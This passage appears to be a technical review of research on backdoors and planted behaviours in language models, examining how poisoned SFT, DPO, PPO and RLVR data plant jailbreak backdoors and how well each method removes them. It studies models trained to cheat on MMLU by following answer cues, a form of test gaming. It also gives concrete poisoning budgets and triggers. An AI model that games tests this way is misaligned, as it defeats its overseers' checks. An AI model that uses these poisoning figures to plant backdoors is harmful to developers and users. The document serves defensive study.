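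The classifiers that Min and colleagues had cleaned using triggered images with correct labels also resisted retraining. A developer who knows the trigger can therefore make the backdoor harder to restore as well as lower its success rate, at least in these classifiers. The team found that this cleaning moved the weights further from the backdoored model, along the path back to it, than the other defences did.

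Researchers can also look for a backdoor's residue without retraining the model. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) reactivated backdoors in defended models by slightly altering the original trigger, without changing any weights. They call these backdoors dormant.

A newer test used LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes both images and text. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that 50 poisoned examples restored the backdoor to a high success rate after two older defences, but that it returned much more slowly after the paper's own method. The slower return shows a difference between the defences. However, the test did not include a clean model for comparison, so the 50 examples might have been enough to plant a backdoor in a model that had never had one.

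### Poison in the DPO data

Sanderson and colleagues base their claim of deactivation on runs in which they poisoned two training stages with the same trigger. In the DPO data, they added the trigger to some prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected replies. The table gives their results for Qwen3 1.7B. The counts are approximate and assume that DPO used all 42,537 pairs in this part of HH-RLHF.

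| Refusals poisoned in SFT | Pairs poisoned in DPO | Poisoned examples in total | Attack success after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | Up to 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 640 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 450 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 300 | 60.8% |

The team treats 1.5% as a fixed budget and concludes that an attacker does better to split it between the stages. But the DPO dataset is much larger, so 0.5% is about 22 examples in SFT and about 213 pairs in DPO. The split attack used about 30% fewer poisoned examples than the attack on DPO alone and still did better, so comparing percentages understates its advantage.

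The number of poisoned examples also explains why the attack in the last row did worse than the split attack. It used fewer of them, although its percentages add up to more. Souly and colleagues argue for counting poisoned examples in fine-tuning data too.

The difference between 92.8% and 100% is 18 requests out of 250. That is more than sampling error in the test would produce, but two training runs on the same data might also differ by this much. The 22 poisoned SFT examples had at least as much effect as another 213 poisoned DPO pairs, which is better evidence of a head start. The success rate also rose faster during DPO when the SFT data contained poison.

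A model with a backdoor from SFT thus needs less DPO poison than a clean one. But this doesn't show that part of the backdoor survives clean DPO, because these models went straight from poisoned SFT to poisoned DPO. The poisoned pairs may have kept the clean pairs from removing the backdoor. To show that clean DPO deactivates a backdoor without removing it, the researchers would have had to complete clean DPO first, then add new poison and compare the result with a model that had never been backdoored.

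### Poison in the reward model

With PPO, poisoning 5% of the reward model's preference data had almost no effect after clean SFT, and an SFT backdoor almost disappeared under a clean reward model. Combining the two attacks gave high success rates in the larger models. In Llama-3 8B, poisoning as little as 0.5% of the refusals was enough for PPO with the poisoned reward model to produce clearly more harmful answers to triggered requests.

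Sampling probably explains this dependence. PPO can reward only the responses the policy produces. At a poison rate of 5%, about 2,100 prompts carry the trigger. A clean model that complies with one triggered request in 1,000 would produce about two compliant answers in a pass over those prompts, so the poisoned reward model would have very few compliant answers to reward. A model that complies 90% of the time would produce about 1,900.

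DPO doesn't have this limitation, because each poisoned pair already contains the reply the attacker wants, whether or not the model would have written it. This would explain why poisoned DPO data can plant a backdoor on its own. The success of the combined PPO attack would then not be evidence of a dormant backdoor, since PPO, too, began while the SFT backdoor was still active.

Sampling doesn't explain why Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combined attack even when the team poisoned 10% of the reward model's data. The team suggests that a model needs a certain capacity for the attack to work. However, one caption in the paper contradicts the 1.7B result by attributing all the successful PPO combinations to that model. Separate reward scores for Llama-3 8B do confirm that both kinds of poison were necessary.

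### Clean DPO between two poisoned stages

Only one experiment tested whether new poison could revive a backdoor after clean preference training had suppressed it. The team poisoned the SFT data, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with 5% poison in the reward model's data. The backdoor did not return in Llama-3 8B, although the same amount of reward-model poison had worked when applied directly after SFT. Qwen3 8B gave similar results. When the team planted the backdoor in the DPO data instead, it persisted through PPO with the poisoned reward model.

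This result is evidence against the claim of deactivation, but it doesn't show that clean DPO erased the backdoor. PPO can easily miss what remains of a backdoor because the reward model can reinforce the payload only after the model produces it. In the earlier calculation, the backdoored model complied with one triggered request in 2,400 after clean DPO. PPO with 2,100 triggered prompts would sample about one compliant answer per pass and would probably fail to revive the backdoor, even though the model's odds of complying were still 9,000 times those of a clean model.

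Training on a small amount of poisoned SFT or DPO data would be a more sensitive test, since neither method requires the model to produce a compliant response first. The team did not try this after clean DPO.

Another experiment offers a faint sign of a residue. The team gave Llama-3 8B one trigger phrase in SFT and a different one in DPO, poisoning 1% of the relevant data each time. The clean reward model then gave the following average scores, where lower means more harmful:

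- 1.14 for answers to requests with no trigger
- 0.44 for answers to requests with the SFT trigger
- −5.23 for answers to requests with the DPO trigger

Some effect of the SFT trigger may therefore have survived DPO, even though the DPO data did not contain it. But the poisoned DPO pairs also trained the model to comply when a different phrase followed a harmful request, and this behavior may have generalized to other phrases. Testing the SFT trigger on a model with poison only in its DPO data would have distinguished between these explanations. When the second stage was PPO, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect.

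The Llama model trained to talk like a pirate is still the clearest case of training that suppressed a language model's backdoor without erasing it. The backdoor's payload returned along with the model's normal style. That training was supervised, and whether preference training can also suppress a backdoor without erasing it remains an open question.

### How much poison preference training needs

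Preference training can plant backdoors as well as remove them, and the amount of poisoned data required depends on the method. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, found that corrupting a reward model is easy but passing the corruption on to the policy is much harder. They used the trigger word "SUDO" and tested Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on the same part of HH-RLHF.

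Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, or about 212, reduced the 7B reward model's agreement with the raters on triggered prompts from 73% to 43%. Agreement on ordinary prompts stayed at about 75%, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. With 5% of the pairs poisoned, agreement on triggered prompts was 28%. A reward model that exactly reversed the clean model's choices would agree with the raters 27% of the time, so the reversal was almost complete.

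At both model sizes, the policy gave harmful answers to triggered prompts only when about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 pairs, was poisoned. Poisoning 3% was enough if PPO made two passes over the data instead of one, or if the attacker targeted only one harmful topic. Rando and Tramèr note that the attacker can't choose what the policy writes during PPO, which fits the sampling explanation. They also suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because it already has to handle frequent disagreement among raters.

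Rando and Tramèr's result seems to conflict with the later finding that poisoning 5% of the reward model's data does almost nothing on its own. A likely reason is that they also poisoned the SFT data in their main experiments. They state that the attack also works with clean SFT data, but the later finding makes it less clear how generally this holds. Both findings may be correct, since the models, triggers and training settings differed.

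The studies also disagree about SFT. Rando and Tramèr found that poisoned SFT alone did not create a backdoor that worked on new topics, whereas Sanderson and colleagues created one with 90 examples. This may be because the 90 examples contained openly compliant answers, while Rando and Tramèr used the rejected replies in HH-RLHF, which are often barely harmful. In one pair about ambushing a politician, the assistant claims not to know how in the preferred reply and only remarks that the question is serious in the rejected one, so swapping them teaches a model almost nothing about complying.

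DPO appears easier to poison than PPO. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that poisoning 0.5% of the pairs is enough for DPO, compared with at least 4% for PPO. The lower figure applies only when the attacker selects pairs with an unusually strong influence on DPO. The table shows GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how harmful a poisoned Llama 2 7B model's answers were.

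| Pairs poisoned | Random pairs, 2 passes | Selected pairs, 2 passes | Random pairs, 5 passes | Selected pairs, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, if they were selected, did as much harm after five passes as poisoning 4% at random, but had hardly any effect after two. The PPO figure comes from Rando and Tramèr, who mostly used random pairs and a single pass. Random poisoning therefore required about 4% to 5% of the pairs with either method, and the eightfold difference in the headline comes largely from selecting the pairs and training for longer.

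But selecting which pairs to poison may help an attacker only against DPO. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned the pairs with the most harmful rejected replies, the reward model was hardly easier to corrupt than with random pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO is somewhat protected because it learns a reward model before a policy. Their selection method also required access to a model trained on the clean data, and the most influential pairs for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for Mistral and Gemma. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company will train may have to use random pairs.

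Sanderson and colleagues compared DPO and PPO more fairly, using random pairs, one pass and the same trigger for both. Poisoning 1.5% of the pairs gave a 92.8% success rate with DPO, while poisoning 5% had almost no effect with PPO. However, the objective wasn't the only difference, because the team used full fine-tuning with β set to 0.1 for DPO, and LoRA with β set to 0.3 for PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a larger β makes DPO harder to poison, although its effect in PPO also depends on the scale of the rewards. The evidence supports the view that DPO is easier to poison, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much easier.

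### Poison without preference labels

Sanderson and colleagues did not test GRPO. They reasoned that when a rule-based checker supplies the rewards, an attacker has no preference labels to corrupt. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) show that poisoned prompts can still plant a backdoor. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. Without changing the checker, the team added 200 poisoned prompts on which complying with a harmful request tended to earn a reward and refusing did not.

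With the trigger present, the attack succeeded on 60% to 76% of harmful requests across five models and three kinds of task. A request counted as a success if any of eight attempts worked, so these rates aren't comparable with single-attempt rates. If every request were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, a rate of 69% would mean that about 14% of single attempts succeeded.

Guo and colleagues also compared three ways of planting a jailbreak backdoor. SFT was the most efficient, since about 50 examples matched the effect of 200 RLVR prompts. RLHF was the least efficient and produced the lowest success rates, even though the attacker had to poison both the reward model's data and the prompts for PPO. The table compares SFT with RLVR on Qwen2.5-3B, with all figures in percentages. The last two columns give the attack success rate after a defence.

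| Model | Requests like the poison | Harmful agent and coding tasks | Score on ordinary safety tests | With CleanGen | With CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.9 | 21.7 | 33.6 | 13.5 | 13.0 |
| SFT, 50 examples | 67.4 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 16.0 |
| SFT, 200 examples | 78.8 | 38.9 | 25.5 | 28.5 | 23.5 |
| RLVR, 200 prompts | 68.9 | 81.9 | 32.1 | 57.0 | 61.0 |

The RLVR backdoor needed more poisoned data than the SFT one, but it spread further to new kinds of harmful task and damaged ordinary safety less. It was also much harder to remove. CROW, a form of later training that fine-tunes a model on 100 clean examples while slightly disturbing its inputs, removed most of the SFT backdoor but little of the RLVR one. A backdoor that is easy to plant can therefore also be easy to remove, so developers can't tell which backdoors will last from how much poisoned data each training method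 needs.

This comparison is less certain because the triggers differed. SFT and RLHF used a single made-up word, while RLVR used a long passage of instructions and examples that may itself encourage compliance. When the team added the passage to harmful requests for an unpoisoned Qwen2.5-7B model, the success rate on one benchmark rose from 2% to 18% by one automated judge's scores but fell slightly by another's.

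If the passage does encourage compliance, it would help RLVR plant the backdoor, because GRPO needs some sampled responses to receive higher rewards than others. It could also explain part of the backdoor's resistance to CleanGen, which compares the suspect model's token probabilities with those of a reference model and replaces tokens that look suspicious. A trigger that influences both models would be harder to detect this way. Planting the SFT backdoor with the same long passage would have shown how much of its apparent weakness came from the training method rather than the trigger.

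## Five training algorithms compared at removing a planted behaviour

Most of the experiments described so far ran the training methods one after another or gave them different data, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the algorithm. For a more direct comparison, researchers in a 2026 technical report planted the same behaviours in three models and tried to remove them with SFT, DPO, GRPO, PPO and self-distillation. SFT removed most of the behaviour in every case, while DPO removed almost none in eight cases out of nine. Results for the two RL methods, GRPO and PPO, ranged from complete failure to near-complete success.

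The technical report is ongoing and unreviewed, and several of its numbers need explaining. A peer-reviewed paper that appears to come from the same project contradicts part of the report. A separate study found DPO to be the best of six methods at restoring safety, which seems to reverse the ranking.

### Three cues and five algorithms

The planted behaviour was a form of cheating on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The team added a cue to each question that pointed to an answer, then used SFT to train the model to give that answer whether or not it was right. They used three kinds of cue:

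- a snippet of Python that appears to be the code that grades the answer
- metadata in XML format that lists the answer
- the opinion of an invented authority

After three passes over the data, every model followed the cue on at least 98.5% of questions and almost never mentioned it. This share, which the team calls the exploit rate, corresponds to a backdoor's attack success rate.

Four of the five removal methods have already appeared. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the fifth, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), as training a model on its own samples with the model as its own teacher. The table shows by how many percentage points each method lowered the exploit rate. Each cell lists the results for grading code, metadata and authority, in that order.

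| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.5, 73.6, 70.6 | 93.3, 87.8, 94.4 | 89.0, 87.5, 90.0 |
| GRPO | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 53.1, 57.2, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.5, 0.0 |
| PPO | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 49.7, 75.4, 0.0 | 1.5, 0.5, 0.0 |
| SDFT | 8.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 70.4, 22.5, 11.4 | Not tested |
| DPO | 0.0, 3.7, 0.0 | 2.5, 0.6, 0.0 | 1.0, 68.0, 2.0 |

The team reports means of 83% for SFT, 13% for GRPO and PPO together, 16% for SDFT and 9% for DPO, although the six SDFT results in the table average 19%. Except for SFT, the means summarise the results poorly. Individual RL runs ranged from 0% to 98%, and DPO's mean comes almost entirely from one result.

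The removal data contained the same cues as the planting data, now paired with correct answers, and came from the same part of MMLU, so this was not clean training in the sense used so far. The comparison therefore measures how well each algorithm removes a behaviour when the developer already knows the trigger. SFT has an obvious advantage here because it trains the model directly on the right answer in the situation where the model cheats. The team acknowledges this and leaves open whether the ranking would hold with general safety data.

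GPT-OSS-20B, the largest model, already followed the grading code on 91.5% of questions, the metadata on 88.5% and the authority on 98% before any behaviour was planted. Planting raised these rates by only 2 to 10.5 percentage points. The GPT-OSS results therefore mostly concern a tendency from the model's original training, and they don't show that the ranking for planted behaviours extends to larger models. SFT could still push the rate far below its original level, to about 10%.

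There were also few runs. The SFT results for the two smaller models average two or three runs with different random seeds, but GRPO and PPO had only one run each on Qwen for two of the three cues.

### When every sample earns the same reward

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of responses to the same prompt. Suppose that a model gives the cued answer with probability 0.99. All eight responses in a group will then give it with probability

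0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92.

In those groups, every response earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that only a KL penalty, if there is one, can then change the model. Here the penalty doesn't help remove the planted behaviour, because its reference is the model with that behaviour. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference, so the penalty's gradient is also zero.

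The remaining 8% of groups could still make the training work. If one response in eight earns 1 and the others earn 0, its advantage is √7, or about 2.6, and each of the others gets −0.38. This strongly favours the right answer and makes the next mixed group more likely. If the cued answer had a probability of 0.99, a run of 100 groups would have only about one chance in 3,000 of containing no mixed group. But the logs of the failed runs show zero advantage at every step, so the cued answer must have been much closer to certain. At 0.9999, only about one group in 1,250 is mixed, and a short run may contain none.

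Luck of this kind would explain the uneven results. On Llama with the grading code, GRPO cut the exploit rate by 82 points with one seed, 77 with another and none with a third. However, the team also sampled eight answers to each of 30 prompts from two of the planted Llama models, one on which GRPO worked and one on which it failed, and found them about equally varied. At ordinary sampling temperatures, both models always followed the cue. At the highest temperature, which flattens the probabilities, the model on which GRPO failed gave mixed answers to three prompts and the other model to two. Equal rewards explain why a failed run made no progress, but not why that run failed and another succeeded.

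PPO doesn't normally use groups, but it has much the same difficulty. Its critic soon learns to predict the one reward that the model always gets, after which the advantages are close to zero. Even before then, penalising the cued answer changes little, because the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, or 0.0001 for a token with probability 0.9999. By contrast, SFT supplies the right answer whether or not the model would have sampled it, and its gradient on a correct token's logit is largest when the model gives that token a probability near zero.

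PPO was still less prone to complete failure in one comparison. With the metadata cue on Llama, it removed 98, 32 and 96 points across the three seeds, while GRPO removed nothing with the third. If the same seed number refers to the same planted model, RL could reduce the behaviour in that model.

The team raised the temperature during training to make the responses more varied. This had no effect for the grading code. For the metadata cue, GRPO at a temperature of 1.5 removed the behaviour completely with eight samples per prompt, but not at all with 16. The team suggests that the extra samples dilute the gradient. This is hard to accept because, when right answers are rare, doubling the samples increases the expected push towards the right answer by nearly half. When one response in n is right, its advantage is √(n − 1), and its weight in the group's average is √(n − 1)/n. This weight falls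 from 0.33 to 0.24 when n doubles from 8 to 16, but groups containing both right and wrong answers become almost twice as common. Chance differences between single runs are a simpler explanation.

Other researchers call this problem zero-variance collapse, and *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several remedies. DAPO detects groups whose rewards are all equal and samples again, GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them, and RL-ZVP computes an advantage from the model's uncertainty about each token. The first two save computation when mixed groups are merely uncommon. If only one group in 1,250 is mixed, finding it by resampling takes a lot of computation, and a few SFT examples of the right answer would probably help more.

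### Does DPO stop too early?

The team attributes DPO's failure to "margin saturation". The margin m of a preference pair is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, −log σ(m):

m = β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)].

The gradient of the loss is

−β σ(−m) [ ∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x) ].

Here σ(−m) is the weight that shrinks from one half towards zero during training. The margin m measures change relative to the reference model, not which response is now more probable. If the reference model strongly prefers the wrong answer, m can become large, and the gradient small, before the right answer becomes the more probable one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that the loss at which a pair's order flips depends on how badly the reference model ranked that pair. It also finds that the pairs trained models ranked correctly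 were mostly ones their reference models had already ranked correctly.

Whether saturation can explain the 2026 result depends on β. Rearranging the definition of m gives

π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x) = [π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] × e^(m/β).

Suppose the planted model assigns the cued answer 10,000 times the probability of the right one. The two answers become equally probable when m/β = ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2. The table shows how far training has gone by that point for each of the four values of β tested.

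| β | Margin at which the answers draw level | Gradient factor σ(−m) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training, any β | – | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Saturation is an obstacle at β = 0.5 or 1, where the gradient has nearly vanished before the preferred answer becomes the more probable one. At β = 0.01, the factor has barely changed by that point. Even if the cued answer started out e¹⁰⁰ times as probable, the factor would still be 0.27 when the two became equally probable. A small β should have helped if saturation were the cause. The team tried all four values with two, five and ten passes over the data, on three combinations of model and cue. DPO removed nothing in 35 of the 36 runs and 0.6% in the other. The team takes this as proof that saturation makes the failure structural,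 but it is better evidence that the failure had a different cause.

One possibility is that the pairs did not contain what the model actually writes. The team notes that DPO trains on fixed responses and so never trains on the model's own cheating. Suppose the model nearly always phrases its cued answer one way, and the rejected response uses a different phrasing that the model would produce with a probability of only 10⁻⁸. DPO could make the preferred response a million times as probable relative to the rejected one, which at β = 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.22, without affecting the usual phrasing. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the related point that both responses in a pair can become less probable even while their ratio moves the right way. This explanation requires answers longer than a single letter, because a rejected response that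 was only a letter would be exactly what the model writes, and DPO would have acted on it directly.

The implementation is also suspect. The team reports that the DPO loss on GPT-OSS-20B fell from 1.59 to −7.70, but the standard loss, −log σ(m), is always positive because σ(m) is below 1. It should also start at log 2, about 0.69, if the reference is a frozen copy of the model that enters the DPO stage, as it is in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026). Either the team minimised a different loss or it logged a different quantity. The GPT-OSS results, including DPO's one success, therefore can't count as evidence about standard DPO. The team trained the smaller models with separate software, so they may not have the same fault.

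### Later benign training

The team then continued training the two smaller models on ordinary questions to see whether the planted behaviours would come back. They used correct answers with SFT, rewards for correct answers with GRPO, and preferences for correct answers with DPO. The table gives exploit rates in per cent, averaged over the three cues, the two models and two sources of questions. The GRPO runs have their own starting rates.

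| Removal method | Before | After SFT | After DPO | Before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47.3 | 32.7 | 51.5 | 40.5 → 29.9 |
| GRPO | 70.2 | 34.9 | 73.3 | 70.5 → 68.3 |
| PPO | 66.9 | 35.4 | 69.8 | 69.5 → 69.2 |
| SDFT | 81.9 | 35.5 | 86.2 | 89.7 → 76.2 |
| DPO | 88.7 | 36.1 | 95.6 | 97.5 → 92.5 |

After benign SFT, every group of models followed the cues on between 33% and 36% of questions, regardless of how well the earlier removal had worked. Models that never had the planted behaviour did so on about 29% of questions after the same kind of SFT. DPO raised the rate slightly in every row, and GRPO's effect was mostly small.

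In the first row, the two models treated with SFT started this stage at 47%, but the main results imply an average of about 20% for the same models. The treatment may have worked less well on new questions, in which case the headline result of 83% overstates its effect.

The team also concluded that SFT had erased the behaviour instead of suppressing it, because exploit rates after SFT (26% to 34%) were no higher than those of models without the planted behaviour (33% to 44%). But elsewhere they report a much lower baseline of 19.3% for Qwen with the grading code, and that model still had a rate of 37.5% after SFT. More importantly, equal exploit rates don't show how easily the behaviour would return.

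In one case, the planted behaviour did seem to return. DPO had cut GPT-OSS-20B's metadata exploit rate to 31%, and a second, benign round of DPO raised it to 90.5%. But the original model's rate was 88.5%, so the model may simply have reverted to its original behaviour. Benign SFT had the opposite effect in two cases where treatment of this model had failed. With the grading code, it cut the exploit rate from 97.5% to 28% in the DPO-treated version and from 97% to 15% in the PPO-treated version.

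### A reviewed successor

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) appear to continue the same project in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They again planted the behaviour of following a cue to a wrong answer, this time on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question. The training examples include written reasoning that mentions the cue partway through and then follows it. To remove the behaviour, they trained the model on 1,000 different questions that also contained cues but were paired with sound reasoning and correct answers. They ran each method with three seeds.

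They also changed the measure. The exploit rate is now the share of questions, among those the model answers correctly without the cue, where it switches to the planted option when the cue is present. The original GPT-OSS-20B scores 26% on this measure, so the new test leaves much more room for a planted effect than the old one.

PEARL, the paper's own method, is a version of GRPO that starts some responses partway through examples of the model's cheating and rewards the model for recovering. The table also includes SFT and ordinary GRPO. The relearning column gives the exploit rate after another 2,000 examples of cheating. All figures are percentages.

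| Model | GPT-OSS-20B: exploit rate | GPT-OSS-20B: after relearning | Qwen3-4B: exploit rate | Qwen3-4B: accuracy without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1 | – | 19.8 | 53.8 |
| With planted behaviour | 70.3 | – | 71.9 | 46.8 |
| After SFT | 5.9 | 35.5 | 3.9 | 47.4 |
| After GRPO | 6.6 | 36.3 | 74.8 | 25.1 |
| After brief SFT, then GRPO | 7.2 | – | 1.3 | 40.8 |
| After PEARL | 2.0 | 21.8 | 1.6 | 49.7 |

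GRPO did about as well as SFT, although in the earlier work it had removed essentially none of the planted behaviour from GPT-OSS-20B. The behaviour was less deterministic this time, so many groups presumably contained both responses that followed the cue and responses that didn't. If each response had an independent 70% chance of following the cue, all four responses in a group would follow it only 24% of the time.

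GRPO's failure on Qwen3-4B is harder to explain, because the planted exploit rate was almost the same. He and colleagues attribute it to too little variation among the model's responses, and a single pass of SFT beforehand fixed it. But if the advantages were all zero, the model should not have changed, yet its accuracy without a cue fell by almost half. The training must therefore have produced gradients that harmed it. The reward may be the cause, because GRPO gave the planted answer −1 and any other wrong answer −0.2, so in a group with no right answer it favoured wrong answers other than the planted one. PEARL discarded those responses, so the new starting points may not be the only reason it outperformed GRPO on Qwen.

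The relearning results also bear on whether SFT erases more than RL. On GPT-OSS-20B, where both methods had worked, the behaviour returned to nearly the same level after SFT as after RL. This may not mean that traces of the behaviour had survived, because a model that had never cheated would also learn to cheat from 2,000 examples, and the results for this behaviour don't include such a model for comparison.

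He and colleagues made such a comparison for a second behaviour. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, after which it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions about 30% of the time. This behaviour has no specific trigger, so they treated it with 500 general safety questions instead of targeted examples. They then trained the models on insecure code again. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers during this training.

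| Model | Before relearning | 2,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.5 | 13.3 | 26.5 |
| After SFT | 3.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| After brief SFT, then GRPO | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| After brief SFT, then PEARL | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

All the treated models relearned the behaviour more slowly than the original model learned it, so the relearning test shows no sign of a head start. But training on the safety questions may have hidden one, because it discouraged harmful answers in general, and the original model had no such training.

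SFT also lost its lead here, where the removal data no longer matched the behaviour. This partly answers the question the earlier team left open. GRPO without prior SFT left 0.25% harmful answers, and 3.2% after 18,000 relearning examples. The reward probably helped GRPO as well. It was a score from 0 to 100, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so eight different answers will seldom get exactly the same score.

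Later SFT on 6,000 ordinary mathematics and programming examples had mixed effects on the cheating models. On GPT-OSS-20B, it raised the exploit rate from 5.9% to 11.1% where SFT had earlier been used to remove the cheating, and from 6.6% to 12.4% where GRPO had been used. Both rates remained well below the original model's 26%. On Qwen3-4B, the same training cut the rate from 74.8% to 5.2% in the models on which GRPO had failed. The examples contained no cues, but training on them removed nearly all of the cue-triggered behaviour, as benign SFT had in the earlier experiments.

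He and colleagues did not test DPO, PPO or SDFT. The reviewed paper corrects the earlier account of GRPO but leaves the DPO result unconfirmed.

### DPO at restoring safety

In the peer-reviewed study *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion about DPO. They made four safety-trained open models unsafe, then tried to make them safe again. To make the models unsafe, they used 390 harmful questions in 13 categories, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. To reverse this, they used either 950 preference pairs from the safe-rlhf dataset or 500 from HH-RLHF.

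They compared six methods in both roles. LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3 are forms of SFT that train different small additions to the weights. The other two, DPO and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), learn from preferences. ORPO adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss and uses no reference model. The table gives the percentage of 1,900 harmful test questions that drew an unsafe answer after the first step, as judged by a majority of three classifiers. It also includes full SFT for comparison.

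| Method used to make the model unsafe | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 2.2 | 28.8 |
| LoRA | 73.6 | 8.9 | 59.0 |
| QLoRA | 68.2 | 11.0 | 54.7 |
| AdaLoRA | 76.0 | 2.4 | 50.1 |
| IA3 | 52.0 | 2.1 | 36.0 |
| Full SFT | 73.7 | 51.3 | 71.1 |
| DPO | 41.5 | 22.6 | 41.6 |
| ORPO | 75.8 | 79.6 | 75.4 |

DPO was poor at planting harmful behaviour. ORPO did better with the same pairs, learning rate and adapter size, so the difference must come from the loss. ORPO probably did better because its SFT term directly raises the probability of each token in the harmful answer. DPO's loss can fall when refusals become less probable, even if no particular harmful answer becomes likely. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this when they decoded Gemma's intermediate layers on one harmful prompt. Layers that had produced words of apology produced words of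 hesitation after DPO and words for harmful acts after ORPO.

The ranking changed in the second step, on Llama and Gemma. DPO reduced unsafe answers the most on Llama overall, but it also damaged general ability the most. Zhang and colleagues suggest that SFT and ORPO overfit to the wording of the safe examples, whereas DPO learns what separates the safer response from the other one. Training on HH-RLHF restored much less safety than training on safe-rlhf. With HH-RLHF, the four forms of SFT reduced unsafe answers by no more than 20 points in the Llama models that LoRA, QLoRA and AdaLoRA had made unsafe.

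DPO's lead did not extend to Llama models made unsafe with LoRA or QLoRA. These cases are the closest to the cheating models, which also acquired their behaviour through SFT. DPO had hardly made Llama unsafe, so restoring that model is little evidence of DPO's strength, and IA3 had made Llama only partly unsafe. The clearest cases in which DPO undid serious damage better than the alternatives are therefore the models made unsafe with AdaLoRA and ORPO.

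Realignment did not always fully reverse the damage. Zhang and colleagues used ORPO to misalign and then realign Llama five times. With each round, the misaligned models became slightly less unsafe and the realigned models slightly less safe. This happened even when they used the same dataset for both steps and only swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

The two rankings can both be right because the tasks and the measures differ. The unsafe Llama models still gave safe answers to about a quarter of the test questions and had learned to refuse in their original training, so DPO only had to make an existing response more likely. If a harmful answer is three times as probable as a refusal, a margin of 0.11 at β = 0.1 is enough to make them equally probable. In a model that follows a cue nearly 100% of the time, the right answer starts with a much lower probability. The safety measure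 also counts almost any answer that isn't harmful as safe, including a vague or broken one, so it may overstate the success of a method that also damages general ability.

Still, these differences don't explain why DPO achieved nothing across a wide range of settings in the unreviewed comparison. Sanderson and colleagues applied clean DPO to a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, and it almost completely suppressed the backdoor in four models. DPO can therefore suppress a strong planted behaviour, so the near-zero results probably come from the particular preference pairs or a training error rather than a limit of the method. A rerun with rejected responses sampled from the cheating models, and with a loss that starts at 0.69, would distinguish between these explanations.

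## Why the training methods leave different amounts behind

SFT and KL-penalised RL train a model towards different distributions. With unlimited data and a network that could represent any distribution, SFT would erase both watermarks and backdoors on every prompt in its data, while RL would remove what the reward penalises and keep most of the rest. Real training falls well short of both limits, by an amount that depends on the data, the length of training and the strength of the planted pattern.

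### What each method would reach in the limit

Let p(y|x) be the distribution of responses in the SFT data. The average loss on a prompt splits into two parts:

E_p[ −log π(y|x) ] = H(p) + KL( p ‖ π ).

H(p) is the entropy of the data, which training can't change, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals p. The best model therefore matches the data distribution exactly. The starting model doesn't appear in the expression, so the best model keeps none of its preferences on prompts that the data cover. If the data are unmarked, the share of green tokens falls to the level expected by chance. If the data include triggered prompts with responses that lack the payload, the payload's probability falls to zero.

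For RL, writing out the KL penalty turns the objective for one prompt into

J(π) = E_π[ r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y|x) − β log π(y|x) ].

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ).

Taking logarithms and multiplying by β shows that r + β log π_ref equals β log π* + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

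J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL( π ‖ π* ).

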